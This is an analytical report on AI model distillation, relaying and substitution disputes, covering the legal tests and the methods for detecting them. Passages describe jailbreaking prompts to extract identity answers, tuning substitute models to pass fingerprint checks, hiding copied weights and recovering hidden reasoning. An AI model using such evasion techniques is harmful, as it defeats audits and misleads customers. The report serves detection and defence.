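林 (2026) separates relaying from distilling in a Taiwanese news report, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. After training, a student model answers without its teacher, while a company that relays questions needs the outside model for every answer. The two also mislead people about different things. If Moonshot had only distilled Claude, its customers would have been right to think that Kimi was answering them, but if it relayed their questions to Claude without telling them, they were wrong about that, and anyone who judged Kimi by those answers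 was judging Claude.

Users were also wrong about who was receiving their data. Anthropic gives the example of an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who used Kimi to build an internal system. The engineer's requests contained private code and working login credentials from several Chinese companies, and all of it reached an American competitor of Kimi's developer.

Anthropic's evidence is weaker on what customers knew than on where their requests went. Anthropic can examine the requests that reached its own servers. But it says that Moonshot's users thought they were using Kimi, and also that it doesn't know whether Moonshot had notified them. It says DeepSeek's customers were "likely" unaware. A notice in the terms of service might weaken the accusation, although few people would expect one to contradict the name on the screen. As 林 points out, outsiders can test published weights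 themselves, but confirming which model answered a question in an online chat requires the service's own records.

News coverage has sometimes made the allegation broader than it is. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, writes that Anthropic accused all seven laboratories of relaying customer requests through Claude. Anthropic accuses only Moonshot and DeepSeek of giving customers Claude's answers. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave users Claude's answers when Xiaomi replayed their saved conversations, so those users apparently got their answers from the model they had asked for.

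### How the companies and China's regulator responded

Moonshot declined to comment on the allegations, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation* notes that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. In July, before Anthropic's report, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) described researchers who saw no evidence that Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3.

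All of these replies concern distillation, so none of them addresses the claim about relaying. A company could relay its customers' questions to Claude or train on Claude's answers, and it could do either without the other.

China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot because they may have sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan adds that officials summoned all seven laboratories and questioned staff at Moonshot and DeepSeek, but had not decided on any penalty by 22 September. The investigation suggests that officials took the allegation seriously, but doesn't confirm that it is true. On these accounts, officials are concerned that data may have leaked to a foreign company, and they could find that it did without deciding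 whether customers had been misled about the model.

### Reused weights and silence about origin

A developer can also mislead people about where a model's weights came from. In May 2024 a group that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could read images, and presented it as their own cheap rival to GPT-4V. Users soon noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Llama3-V could also read ancient characters on bamboo strips, which MiniCPM's developers had taught their model to do using images they scanned and labelled themselves. The two students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V. Anyone could download MiniCPM's weights for research, so the main wrong was the claim of authorship.

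A case from March 2026 is less clear. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. Within a day or so, a user found an internal model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further, and said about three-quarters of the computing had gone into its own training. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership. One of Cursor's founders acknowledged the company should have named Kimi in its announcement.

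Nobody at Cursor had claimed that the model was built from scratch. The announcement mentioned "continued pretraining", from which a specialist would infer that there was an earlier model. But it didn't name that model, and many customers would not have understood what the phrase implied. Since the owner of the weights had agreed to the arrangement, the only question is whether it can be deceptive to leave out where a model came from.

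Omitting a model's origin can mislead people if the developer's other statements or its presentation of the product lead them to expect a different origin. If the developer only renames the model, whether customers are misled depends on what they normally take a new name to mean. Developers routinely adapt open models, so a well-informed customer might assume nothing about the origin of Cursor's Composer 2. Other customers might reasonably take a company's "own" model to be entirely its own work. Cursor's omission is much weaker evidence of deceptive imitation than Llama3-V's false claim of authorship.

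### The consumer-protection test

American consumer law has a more developed test for both statements and silence. The Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement treats either as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material (likely to affect their choices), whatever the seller intended. If a seller targets a particular group, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

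Service H's GPT-4o-mini would fail this test if the fingerprint is right. The model's name is an express claim about what the customer is buying, and the Commission presumes that express claims are material. The operator could not defend itself by showing that a supplier had misled it too. It could argue that anyone who buys from an unofficial reseller knows the risk. That argument might help a service with suspiciously low prices, but H charged more than OpenAI.

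The test is harder to apply to omissions. In its 1984 decision on International Harvester, which had failed to warn farmers that fuel could spray from its tractors, the Commission distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. A half-truth is a statement that misleads because the seller leaves something out. The Commission treats silence the same way if the circumstances give it a misleading meaning. A pure omission is silence that implies nothing in particular. The Commission decided that a pure omission isn't deceptive, though it can still be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

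If Moonshot relayed requests without telling its customers, its silence was closer to a half-truth, because calling a service Kimi implies that Kimi will answer. The omission was probably material, since many Chinese companies would not knowingly send their code to an American AI developer. Even if Claude's answers were better than Kimi's, the customers would still have been deceived, because the legal test is whether the truth would have affected their choice.

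Composer 2 falls between the two kinds of omission. Some customers might take the new name to mean that the model is original, while others might infer nothing from it. Whether the omission is material also depends on the customer. A hobbyist may not care where the weights came from, but a defence contractor that avoids Chinese models would. A regulator would need evidence of what Cursor's customers understood and cared about.

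In the relaying cases, the American test serves mainly as a standard for comparison. The Commission can act against foreign companies whose conduct causes foreseeable harm in the United States, but most of the customers in Anthropic's examples were in China or Russia.

### Passing off and its reverse

The law of passing off protects a business when someone else exploits its reputation. The leading English case is *Reckitt & Colman v Borden* (1990). Reckitt sold lemon juice in a plastic container shaped like a lemon, and a competitor planned to use a similar one. To win, a business has to show that the public associates its goods or services with a name or appearance, that the competitor is misrepresenting its own products as coming from that business, and that this causes or is likely to cause damage. The misrepresentation doesn't have to be intentional. In the United States, section 43(a)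 of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, provides similar protection.

A reseller that supplies Qwen as GPT-4o-mini is passing off in the usual sense, because it uses OpenAI's reputation to sell another model. OpenAI could complain that customers will blame it for the poor answers. The relaying that Anthropic alleges would be reverse passing off, in which a company sells someone else's product as its own. The original maker loses the credit, and perhaps future customers.

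The U.S. Supreme Court limited such claims in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had copied a television series whose copyright had expired, edited it, and sold the videotapes under its own name. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical product, not whoever created the ideas or content in it. Since Dastar had made its own tapes, it had not misstated their origin. The Court said the result would have been different if Dastar had bought someone else's tapes and repackaged them.

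Relaying resembles repackaging, because Anthropic's model produces each answer and Moonshot adds only its own name. A distilled model is more like Dastar's tapes. Its developer trained and runs it, even if much of what it learned came from Claude, so *Dastar* makes it hard for Anthropic to argue that the developer has misstated its origin. Copied weights are harder to classify, since the developer distributes its own copy of a file that someone else produced. These analogies are imperfect because *Dastar* concerned physical goods, and an online model is usually sold as a service.

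The Lanham Act and consumer-protection law both focus on what people are led to believe, but they protect different victims. Customers generally can't sue under the Lanham Act, which is meant for businesses with a commercial interest at stake. A model's owner can't use consumer-protection law just because someone learned from the model's answers.

### Six cases compared

Alongside the documented cases, the table includes a hypothetical one, in which someone trains a weak model on a strong model's answers so that customers will mistake it for the original, and then sells it under the original's name. The small models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers show that copying a convincing style is feasible. The case is hypothetical because Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the substitutes they detected were distilled, fine-tuned or ordinary models. They also warn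 that a sufficiently faithful copy could pass their identity checks. The entries for Qwen and Kimi depend on Anthropic's allegations being true, and the entry for service H depends on the fingerprint match being correct.

| Case | How the model or service was made | Permission | What was false | Who was misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation from R1 and adaptation of an open Qwen model | Yes: DeepSeek owned the teacher, and Qwen's licence allowed adaptation | Nothing about its two sources | Nobody |
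| Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 | Partly by distillation from Claude | No | Who was using the Claude accounts | Anthropic; also customers, if Alibaba made false claims about the models' origin |
| GPT-4o-mini at shadow API H | Substitution of Qwen2.5-7B, with no training required | Open licence for Qwen, but no right to sell it as OpenAI's model | Which model was answering | Customers, and readers of any papers that relied on it; possibly the operator too |
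| Kimi requests relayed to Claude | Forwarding, followed by distillation from some of the exchanges | No | Which model was answering and who received the data, unless Moonshot had told its customers | Moonshot's customers; also Anthropic, about who was using the accounts |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | Adaptation of Kimi K2.5 | Yes, according to Moonshot | No express falsehood; the announcement omitted the original model | Possibly customers who assumed that Cursor had built the whole model |
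| A weak model tuned to pass as GPT-5 (hypothetical) | Distillation from GPT-5's answers | Possible for the training, but not for the use of the name | Which model was answering, and how capable it was | Customers, and anyone who relied on their results |

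## Can anyone tell afterwards what happened?

An outsider who doubts a model's stated identity or origin rarely sees its developer's records, so they must rely on the text an API returns or, for an open model, the weights. The weakest evidence is the name a model gives itself, and the strongest is a direct comparison of weights. Different kinds of evidence also support different claims. For example, comparing weights can show almost beyond doubt that a developer adapted one model from another, without showing whether the developer also distilled a third.

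### Models that give the wrong name

When a chatbot identifies itself as a rival's product, some people take it as a sign of copying. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) call this error identity confusion in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. About 30% of the 208 users they surveyed thought plagiarism of another model was the likely cause. In one of their examples, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer in a reply to a user. iFlytek denied that Spark was a relabelled ChatGPT and blamed widely used training data that contained OpenAI links.

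The researchers asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions and found identity confusion in seven of them (25.93%). Most of the errors were about who had created the model. By then, Spark gave its own name and maker every time.

Newer models still make the mistake. A 2026 survey, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, tested 102 models with 32 prompts in English and Chinese. Its introduction reports that 36 models named another model at least once, but its results section gives 38. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate of wrong names, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the mistake only in Chinese, where it called itself ChatGPT in reply to one question and attributed itself to DeepSeek in reply to another.

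A model could easily give at least one wrong answer, because the survey sent each model 56 requests, including some repeated prompts. A model that misnamed itself 2% of the time, independently on each request, would have a 68% chance of doing so at least once. The rates for individual models are therefore more informative than the total of 36.

A language model can't look up its own name, so unless its developer has trained it to give a particular answer, it gives whichever name its training data makes likely. Training on a rival's answers can make the rival's name likely, and Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, think this is usually why a model gives a rival's name. Their examples include SOLAR-10.7B and OpenChat 3.5, which both answered that they were OpenAI models. But ordinary web pages about chatbots can have the same effect. A commenter on the 2026 survey pointed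 out that some models trained on text from before 2022 answer that they are Siri or Alexa, though they were almost certainly not trained on those assistants' answers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of models distilled from a rival misname themselves, and so do 30% of other models. An investigator who thinks it equally likely that a model was or wasn't distilled, and then sees a wrong name, should conclude

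$$P(\text{distilled} \mid \text{wrong name}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75.$$

If the investigator had started with a probability of 10%, the wrong name would raise it only to 25%. Nobody knows the real rates, because developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone to sort models into the two groups.

The name a model gives itself is even less useful for detecting substitution. A reseller can put "You are GPT-5" in the system prompt of a cheaper model, and most customers would never see the instruction.

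### Different outputs don't rule out distillation

Li and colleagues attributed identity confusion to hallucination, language models' tendency to make things up. They gave the models the same questions, counted how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and measured the distance between the resulting profiles. Two versions of GPT-2 had similar profiles, but the models that misnamed themselves had profiles quite different from those of the models they named. The researchers concluded that nobody had reused or replicated the named models.

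This is reasonable evidence against relabelling, because the two profiles should have matched if Spark had been ChatGPT under another name. It is poor evidence against distillation, because a student model trained on a few thousand of a rival's mathematical solutions could keep its own style in ordinary prose. The researchers also assumed that the developers were acting in good faith, so their study can't show good faith.

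Even when a model is known to be distilled, comparing its answers with those of other models may not reveal its teacher. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called response similarity evaluation, in which a language model compares answers for style, logic and content and rates their overall similarity from 1 to 5. On mathematics problems, the six models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1 scored only 3.2 to 3.8 against R1. The 70-billion-parameter student scored 3.78 against R1, its teacher, and 3.76 against OpenAI's o1-preview.

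R1 scored 4.68 against o1-preview. If the rating measured distillation, R1 would appear to be distilled from o1-preview far more heavily than R1's acknowledged students are from R1. A simpler explanation is that strong reasoning models tend to write correct solutions in similar ways.

Lee and colleagues checked that distillation raises the rating. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the data used for the evaluation, and its rating on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. But an outside investigator seldom knows which prompts a developer used, and similarity on other prompts may be much lower.

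### What shared web data does to the measurements

Lee and colleagues' other proposed measure is identity consistency evaluation. They start with 50 questions about a model's developer, technology and location, and use automated jailbreaking software to rewrite the prompts until some of them get round the model's trained answers. Another model then checks the replies against known facts. Under the strict version of the score, a reply counts only if it identifies the model as another known model or another company's product. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.25, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost no suspicious replies.

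Web pages full of ChatGPT conversations can raise both measures. A model that trains on those pages may learn ChatGPT's name and its habit of answering in lists, even if its developer never sent OpenAI a prompt. Two developers who use the same pages will also have models that resemble each other. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that models probably absorb other models' outputs from public data, but they still describe high scores as high "distillation degrees".

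Their own results show why that description is misleading. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B had a strict score of 0.211, and the instruction-trained version scored 0.000. Alibaba made the second by training the first further, so any GPT text that went into the base model is also part of the later model's history, even though the extra training removed the visible signs.

A developer can deliberately remove signs of distillation. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it did not have the highest identity score. Its answers mostly named Microsoft as its developer, alone or with OpenAI, and the researchers infer that Microsoft had curated the identity data. A low score may therefore mean that the developer cleaned this data carefully.

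More specific similarities deserve more weight. When Lee and colleagues jailbroke Alibaba's Qwen-Max, 32% of the replies counted under the strict score referred to Claude, and some closely matched the wording of Claude's refusals. The smaller Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. General web text is a less likely explanation for a difference between models from the same company, though Alibaba could have picked up Claude's refusals from a public dataset.

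### Tracing a student's teacher

If similarity to one model proves little, an investigator can compare several candidate teachers. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on the outputs of five larger models, then tried to work out which student had learned from which teacher. Overall similarity between texts was almost useless, scoring about 0.52 at separating the true teacher from the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tried measuring how well each teacher predicted a student's text, but Gemma sometimes predicted its own student's summaries less well than those of other students.

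The researchers got better results from grammar. They reduced sentences to sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, and trained a simple classifier on the most common ones. It picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. But a classifier that used short word sequences reached 44% to 68%, so the improvement was modest. Both methods can only choose from a list of candidate teachers, so they will pick the wrong model if the true teacher isn't on it.

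Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect each candidate teacher's answers and measure how surprising the student finds them, using the average negative log-likelihood per token. Then they do the same with the earlier version, which they call the reference. For a teacher's answer $y$, the score is

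$$f(y) = \ell_{\text{reference}}(y) - \ell_{\text{student}}(y),$$

where $\ell$ is the surprise. A high score means that the student's later training made that teacher's text much more predictable.

Suppose the student's surprise is 1.0 on teacher A's answers and 0.8 on teacher B's, and the earlier version's figures were 1.5 and 0.9. A is more likely to be the teacher, because the later training improved the student's predictions by 0.5 for A and only 0.1 for B. The student's surprise is lower on B's answers because they were already easier to predict before that training.

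The researchers tested this on 19 students they had distilled from three teachers. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. When they used the student's surprise alone, they identified the teacher of two of the seven students taught by Llama and of none of the other 12. In a separate test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also picked R1 out of ten candidates for all six of DeepSeek's distilled models and for s1.1-32B, another model trained on R1's answers.

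Rawat and colleagues' method has two limitations that matter for the current disputes. The investigator needs the probabilities that the student assigns to a given text, which usually means having the student's weights. The investigator also needs the teacher's reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, their success rate on the models distilled from R1 fell to zero. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the method is least reliable for models from the companies that complain most about distillation.

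Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is also harder than picking the most likely one. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for how far the best candidate had to be ahead of the next, then removed the true teacher from the list to test whether the method would wrongly name another model. It did so for none of the 19 students when the threshold had been set using other students of the same teacher, but for five when that teacher was new to the method.

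The researchers also applied the method to models whose history is uncertain. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with the earlier QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference, the best match was R1, which was released between the two. o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top for R1, which also showed some sign of o1's unusually frequent use of special characters. The researchers call these results preliminary. The reference for R1 was a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, so the comparison reflects everything that changed between the two, including new web data. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, helped fund the work and employs one of the six researchers.

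*Poster* describes a way to attach an error rate to such an accusation. An auditor trains 50 "shadow" models on the suspected teacher's reasoning and another 50 on ordinary reference answers, then measures how well each predicts the teacher's text. A single example barely separates the two groups, but the combined score from 500 examples separated them perfectly. The auditor then compares the suspect's score with those of the 50 models that never saw the teacher's reasoning. If none of them matches it, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the innocent explanation were true) is 1/51, or about 0.02.

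The innocent explanation here covers only models trained on reference answers. It leaves out models distilled from another teacher that reasons in a similar way, which might also predict the suspected teacher's text unusually well. The test also assumes that the auditor has some of the suspect's training prompts and uses the same training procedure as the suspect's developer. A provider with detailed logs might have the prompts, but it would rarely know a rival's procedure.

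### How LLMmap identifies a model

A customer who suspects substitution needs to know which model is answering, whatever its history. LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool by Pasquini and colleagues, tries to identify the model behind an application from its replies to eight queries.

They wanted queries whose answers differ between models but stay much the same for any one model, whatever its system prompt or temperature. They began with about 50 and searched for a combination that worked well together. Useful types include questions about a model's training data, requests it should refuse, ethical questions and sentences that mix languages. Even a wrong answer about a model's name can help distinguish it from another model. For example, Phi-3-mini gives its name as GPT-4, while Phi-3-medium correctly gives its name as Phi.

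The software converts each query and reply into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network combines the eight pairs of lists into a single list of 384 numbers, the fingerprint. The researchers trained this network on many simulated applications that used the same models with different instructions and settings, so that it would learn to ignore those differences.

In the simpler version, the network chooses among 42 known models, and was right more than 95% of the time. It must choose one even if the real model is not among the 42. The other version compares the fingerprint with a database and reports the closest entry, which lets users add new models without retraining the network. A large distance from every entry suggests an unknown model, but the closest entry may still be a poor match. A poor match could explain why two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched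 the much weaker GLM-4-9B in the shadow API audit.

Zhang and colleagues, who carried out that audit, also tried LLMmap on three test endpoints that secretly used another model. It missed 5% of those substitutions, and its false-alarm rate on honest endpoints was 3%. If those rates held for 1,000 commercial endpoints, 100 of which secretly used another model, the tool would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 27, so 78% of its flags would be correct. If only 10 endpoints secretly used another model, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct.

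### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether an API's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted reference, such as the published weights of a Llama model or a company's official API. The test isn't meant to identify which model is behind the API.

The tester sends the same prompts to both. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, so they collected 250 answers from each source. They then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, character by character or token by token, and count the positions where the two agree. If $k$ is this measure of agreement, $p$ and $p'$ are two answers from the reference, and $q$ and $q'$ are two from the API, the test statistic estimates

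$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)].$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. If the API and the reference behave identically, mixed pairs agree as often on average as pairs from the same source, and the result is zero. If pairs from the same source agree at 24% of positions but mixed pairs agree at only 18%, the result is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12.

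Chance will produce a result different from zero, so the tester needs to know how large that difference can be. One way is to pool all 500 answers, deal them at random into two new groups and recalculate the statistic, many times over. If only 4 of 999 random deals give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. If the two sources had the same distribution, a gap this large would appear about once in 200 tests, so someone who tests 200 honest endpoints should expect to see about one. A p-value of 0.005 doesn't mean there is a 99.5% chance that the provider has cheated.

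Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that sold access to Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11. They allowed for two standard levels of numerical precision, and failed an endpoint only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. In one set of three sample answers about a book, Perplexity's version gave the same publisher and year every time, while the answers from Meta's weights varied. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the paper discloses his connection to the company.

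None of this shows that Perplexity used a different model. A provider can change a model's answers by quantising it (storing its weights less precisely to save money), fine-tuning it, adding a watermark or getting a setting wrong. Customers may have good reason to object to any of these, but none involves substituting another company's model.

Differences in software can also cause false alarms. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large differences between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and concludes that users cannot fully trust the test. It also found that the test usually failed to detect quantisation in smaller models. The detection rate was often close to 5%, the rate at which the test would flag an unchanged model by chance. Gao and colleagues had reported a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantisation and watermarking, so the test's sensitivity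 seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

A pass is limited evidence too. In Zhang and colleagues' trial with known endpoints, Model Equality Testing missed 18.67% of substitutions. It did about as badly when the substitute came from a different company (GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5) as when it was a close relative of the advertised model. A pass also applies only to the prompts tested. At one shadow API, answers sold as Gemini-2.5-flash passed on competition mathematics but failed on science questions.

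*DiFR* (2025) describes a related method, the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a reference model on their own computer, then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the API's answer among the others. If both use the same model, every rank should be equally common over many prompts. If the API's answers usually rank near one end, the API and the reference model differ in some way. Because the tester needs the reference model's probabilities, the method suits open models better than GPT or Claude.

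All of these tests are less reliable against a provider that expects them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers a provider that uses the cheaper model for only a random subset of requests, which makes the difference harder to detect. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a provider can tune a weaker model to pass some current fingerprint checks.

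### Comparing weights

If both models are open, an investigator can compare their weights directly. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately should have largely unrelated weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. The investigator can treat two matching blocks of weights as long lists of numbers and calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. For two lists of a million independent random numbers centred on zero, it would typically be within a few thousandths of zero. A value of 0.99 across most of a large model would be very hard to explain unless one model started from the other's weights or both started from a third model's.

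Similar architecture is much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues list Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, as a case of identity confusion because a developer noticed that it used the design of Meta's LLaMA with two blocks of weights renamed. The renaming hid the use of LLaMA's design, but the names and layout of the weights don't show where their values came from. A company can train a model from scratch using a published design.

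Someone who wants to hide copied weights can reorder a model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but defeats a simple comparison of the weights. REEF, a method that Li and colleagues mention, uses kernel alignment, which reordering doesn't affect. The investigator runs both models on the same texts and checks whether the same pairs of texts produce similar internal states in each model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* notes that an auditor with only API access can't see a model's weights or internal states, so neither comparison works on closed models.

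Comparing two models' weights can give strong evidence that one was adapted from the other, but it is a poor test for distillation. For example, the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B should closely resemble those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was adapted from, but not those of R1, its teacher.

### Choosing a test, and the question of intent

An investigator has to choose a test that fits the accusation. The table lists the claims each result can support and what else could produce that result.

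| Evidence | What the investigator needs | What a positive result supports | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives a rival's name | Text replies | The rival's name was prominent in training | Web pages about chatbots; a misleading system prompt |
| Similar answers | Text replies from both models | The models behave alike | Shared data; similar ability |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Both versions' probabilities and the teacher's reasoning traces | Later training moved the student towards that teacher | The true teacher is missing from the list; shared web data |
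| Shadow models | The student's probabilities or token choices, and some of its training prompts | The student learned from the teacher's reasoning | A similar teacher; a different training procedure |
| LLMmap | Replies to eight queries | A known model is the closest match | An unlisted model; a close relative; deliberate tuning |
| Model Equality Testing | Many replies from the API and a reference | The API's answers differ from the reference | Quantisation; settings; software |
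| Weight comparison | Both sets of weights | The models share an ancestor | Permitted adaptation; a third model from which both descend |

None of these tests can establish intent from outputs alone. If service H's GPT-4o-mini was really Qwen2.5-7B, customers would have received the same text whether the operator chose Qwen or a supplier had misled the operator. Because the text is equally likely under both explanations, it doesn't change the probability of either. Outputs also can't show whether a student model's developer chose Claude as a teacher or bought a dataset without knowing that Claude had written it.

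It would be especially suspicious if a service used the advertised model for well-known test questions and a cheaper one for everything else, because it would be hard to believe that this happened by accident. Even then, an investigator would need the service's routing rules, invoices or internal messages to find out who set it up and whether the company selling the service knew.

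## What does each distinction imply for defences?

A company that wants to stop distillation can check who opens accounts, block suspicious requests or change the answers it returns. None of this helps a customer who pays for GPT-5 and gets a cheaper model, because that customer needs proof of which model answered. Similarly, according to CNAS, American AI companies invested heavily in protecting their models' weights from theft, but distillation gets round those protections because it needs only the models' answers.

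### Keeping distillers out

If the problem is access without permission, a provider can vet accounts more strictly and close them more readily. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It said it had also built classifiers to detect signs of distillation in API traffic, including attempts to draw out reasoning for use as training data.

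Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against a large operation. Anthropic describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. The company therefore looks for coordinated activity across accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, because a distiller who loses access to Claude can try another model.

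Even an accurate detector will flag many honest customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers. A detector catches 99% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts, so it flags 990 distillers and 9,990 honest customers:

$$P(\text{distiller} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{990}{990 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.09.$$

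A provider that banned every flagged account would lose about ten honest customers for each distiller it removed.

A second check can help a great deal. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage filter against jailbreaks, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. If the provider in the example added a second check with the same error rates, about 980 distillers and 100 honest customers would fail both checks, so 91% of the final flags would be correct. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag an academic who sends thousands of similar prompts to evaluate a model.

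Evidence about groups of accounts is useful for the same reason. Many honest customers send repetitive prompts, but few share payment details and a timetable with hundreds of other accounts.

A provider can also sue after a ban, although it may not be able to enforce a judgment abroad.

### Anthropic's October 2026 figures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that new defences have reduced the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, these defences restrict how reasoning data can move between accounts, use a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and penalise persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

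KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes some of the restrictions. API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer change certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can't read reasoning that the newer ones wrote. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of connected accounts, sometimes within two hours of the start of an operation.

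According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic found that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure doesn't cover Claude's ordinary answers, which a student model can also learn from.

The measurement also covers only Anthropic's own platform. KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited it and that it can't show whether distillers have moved to other providers. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences. Its count must also depend on recognising distillers, so it would miss any reasoning taken by an operation Anthropic hadn't detected.

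The 99% figure also doesn't measure how much worse the resulting student models will be. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. If exchanges also fell by 99%, about 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its six R1 students. The reduction could still matter if it deprived distillers of the most useful material or made them pay much more for it.

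### Hiding the reasoning

Providers try to keep reasoning traces from users because the traces are so useful for training other models. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and that Anthropic has done the same with Claude 4. A summary might include the fact that the model tried two methods and checked the result, but leave out the calculations. A student model trained on such summaries would be exposed to the plan but have few examples of how to carry it out.

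Hiding a model's reasoning works only if users can't get the model to repeat it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had written in response to an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test was adaptive, so it was more demanding than a fixed list of prompts. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and the comparison changes both the model and the safeguards.

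Such a change would greatly increase a distiller's costs if the provider charged for failed attempts. An attacker who succeeds with probability $p$ needs an average of $1/p$ attempts per success, which is about two at 54% and 500 at 0.2%. At a hypothetical price of one cent per attempt, a million traces would cost about $18,500 at the higher success rate and $5 million at the lower one. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, according to KultureGeek.

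A defence that hides only a model's reasoning still leaves a student model a great deal to learn from, because users normally see final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. To study how cyber skills pass to a student, OpenAI used training on this visible material as the baseline and tested how much more a student gains from the exact reasoning.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also change the answers themselves. Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling in 2025. It alters the teacher's choice of tokens so that the resulting text is worse training material. A discussion on Hugging Face explains the rule, which can be written as

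$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(x) + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right).$$

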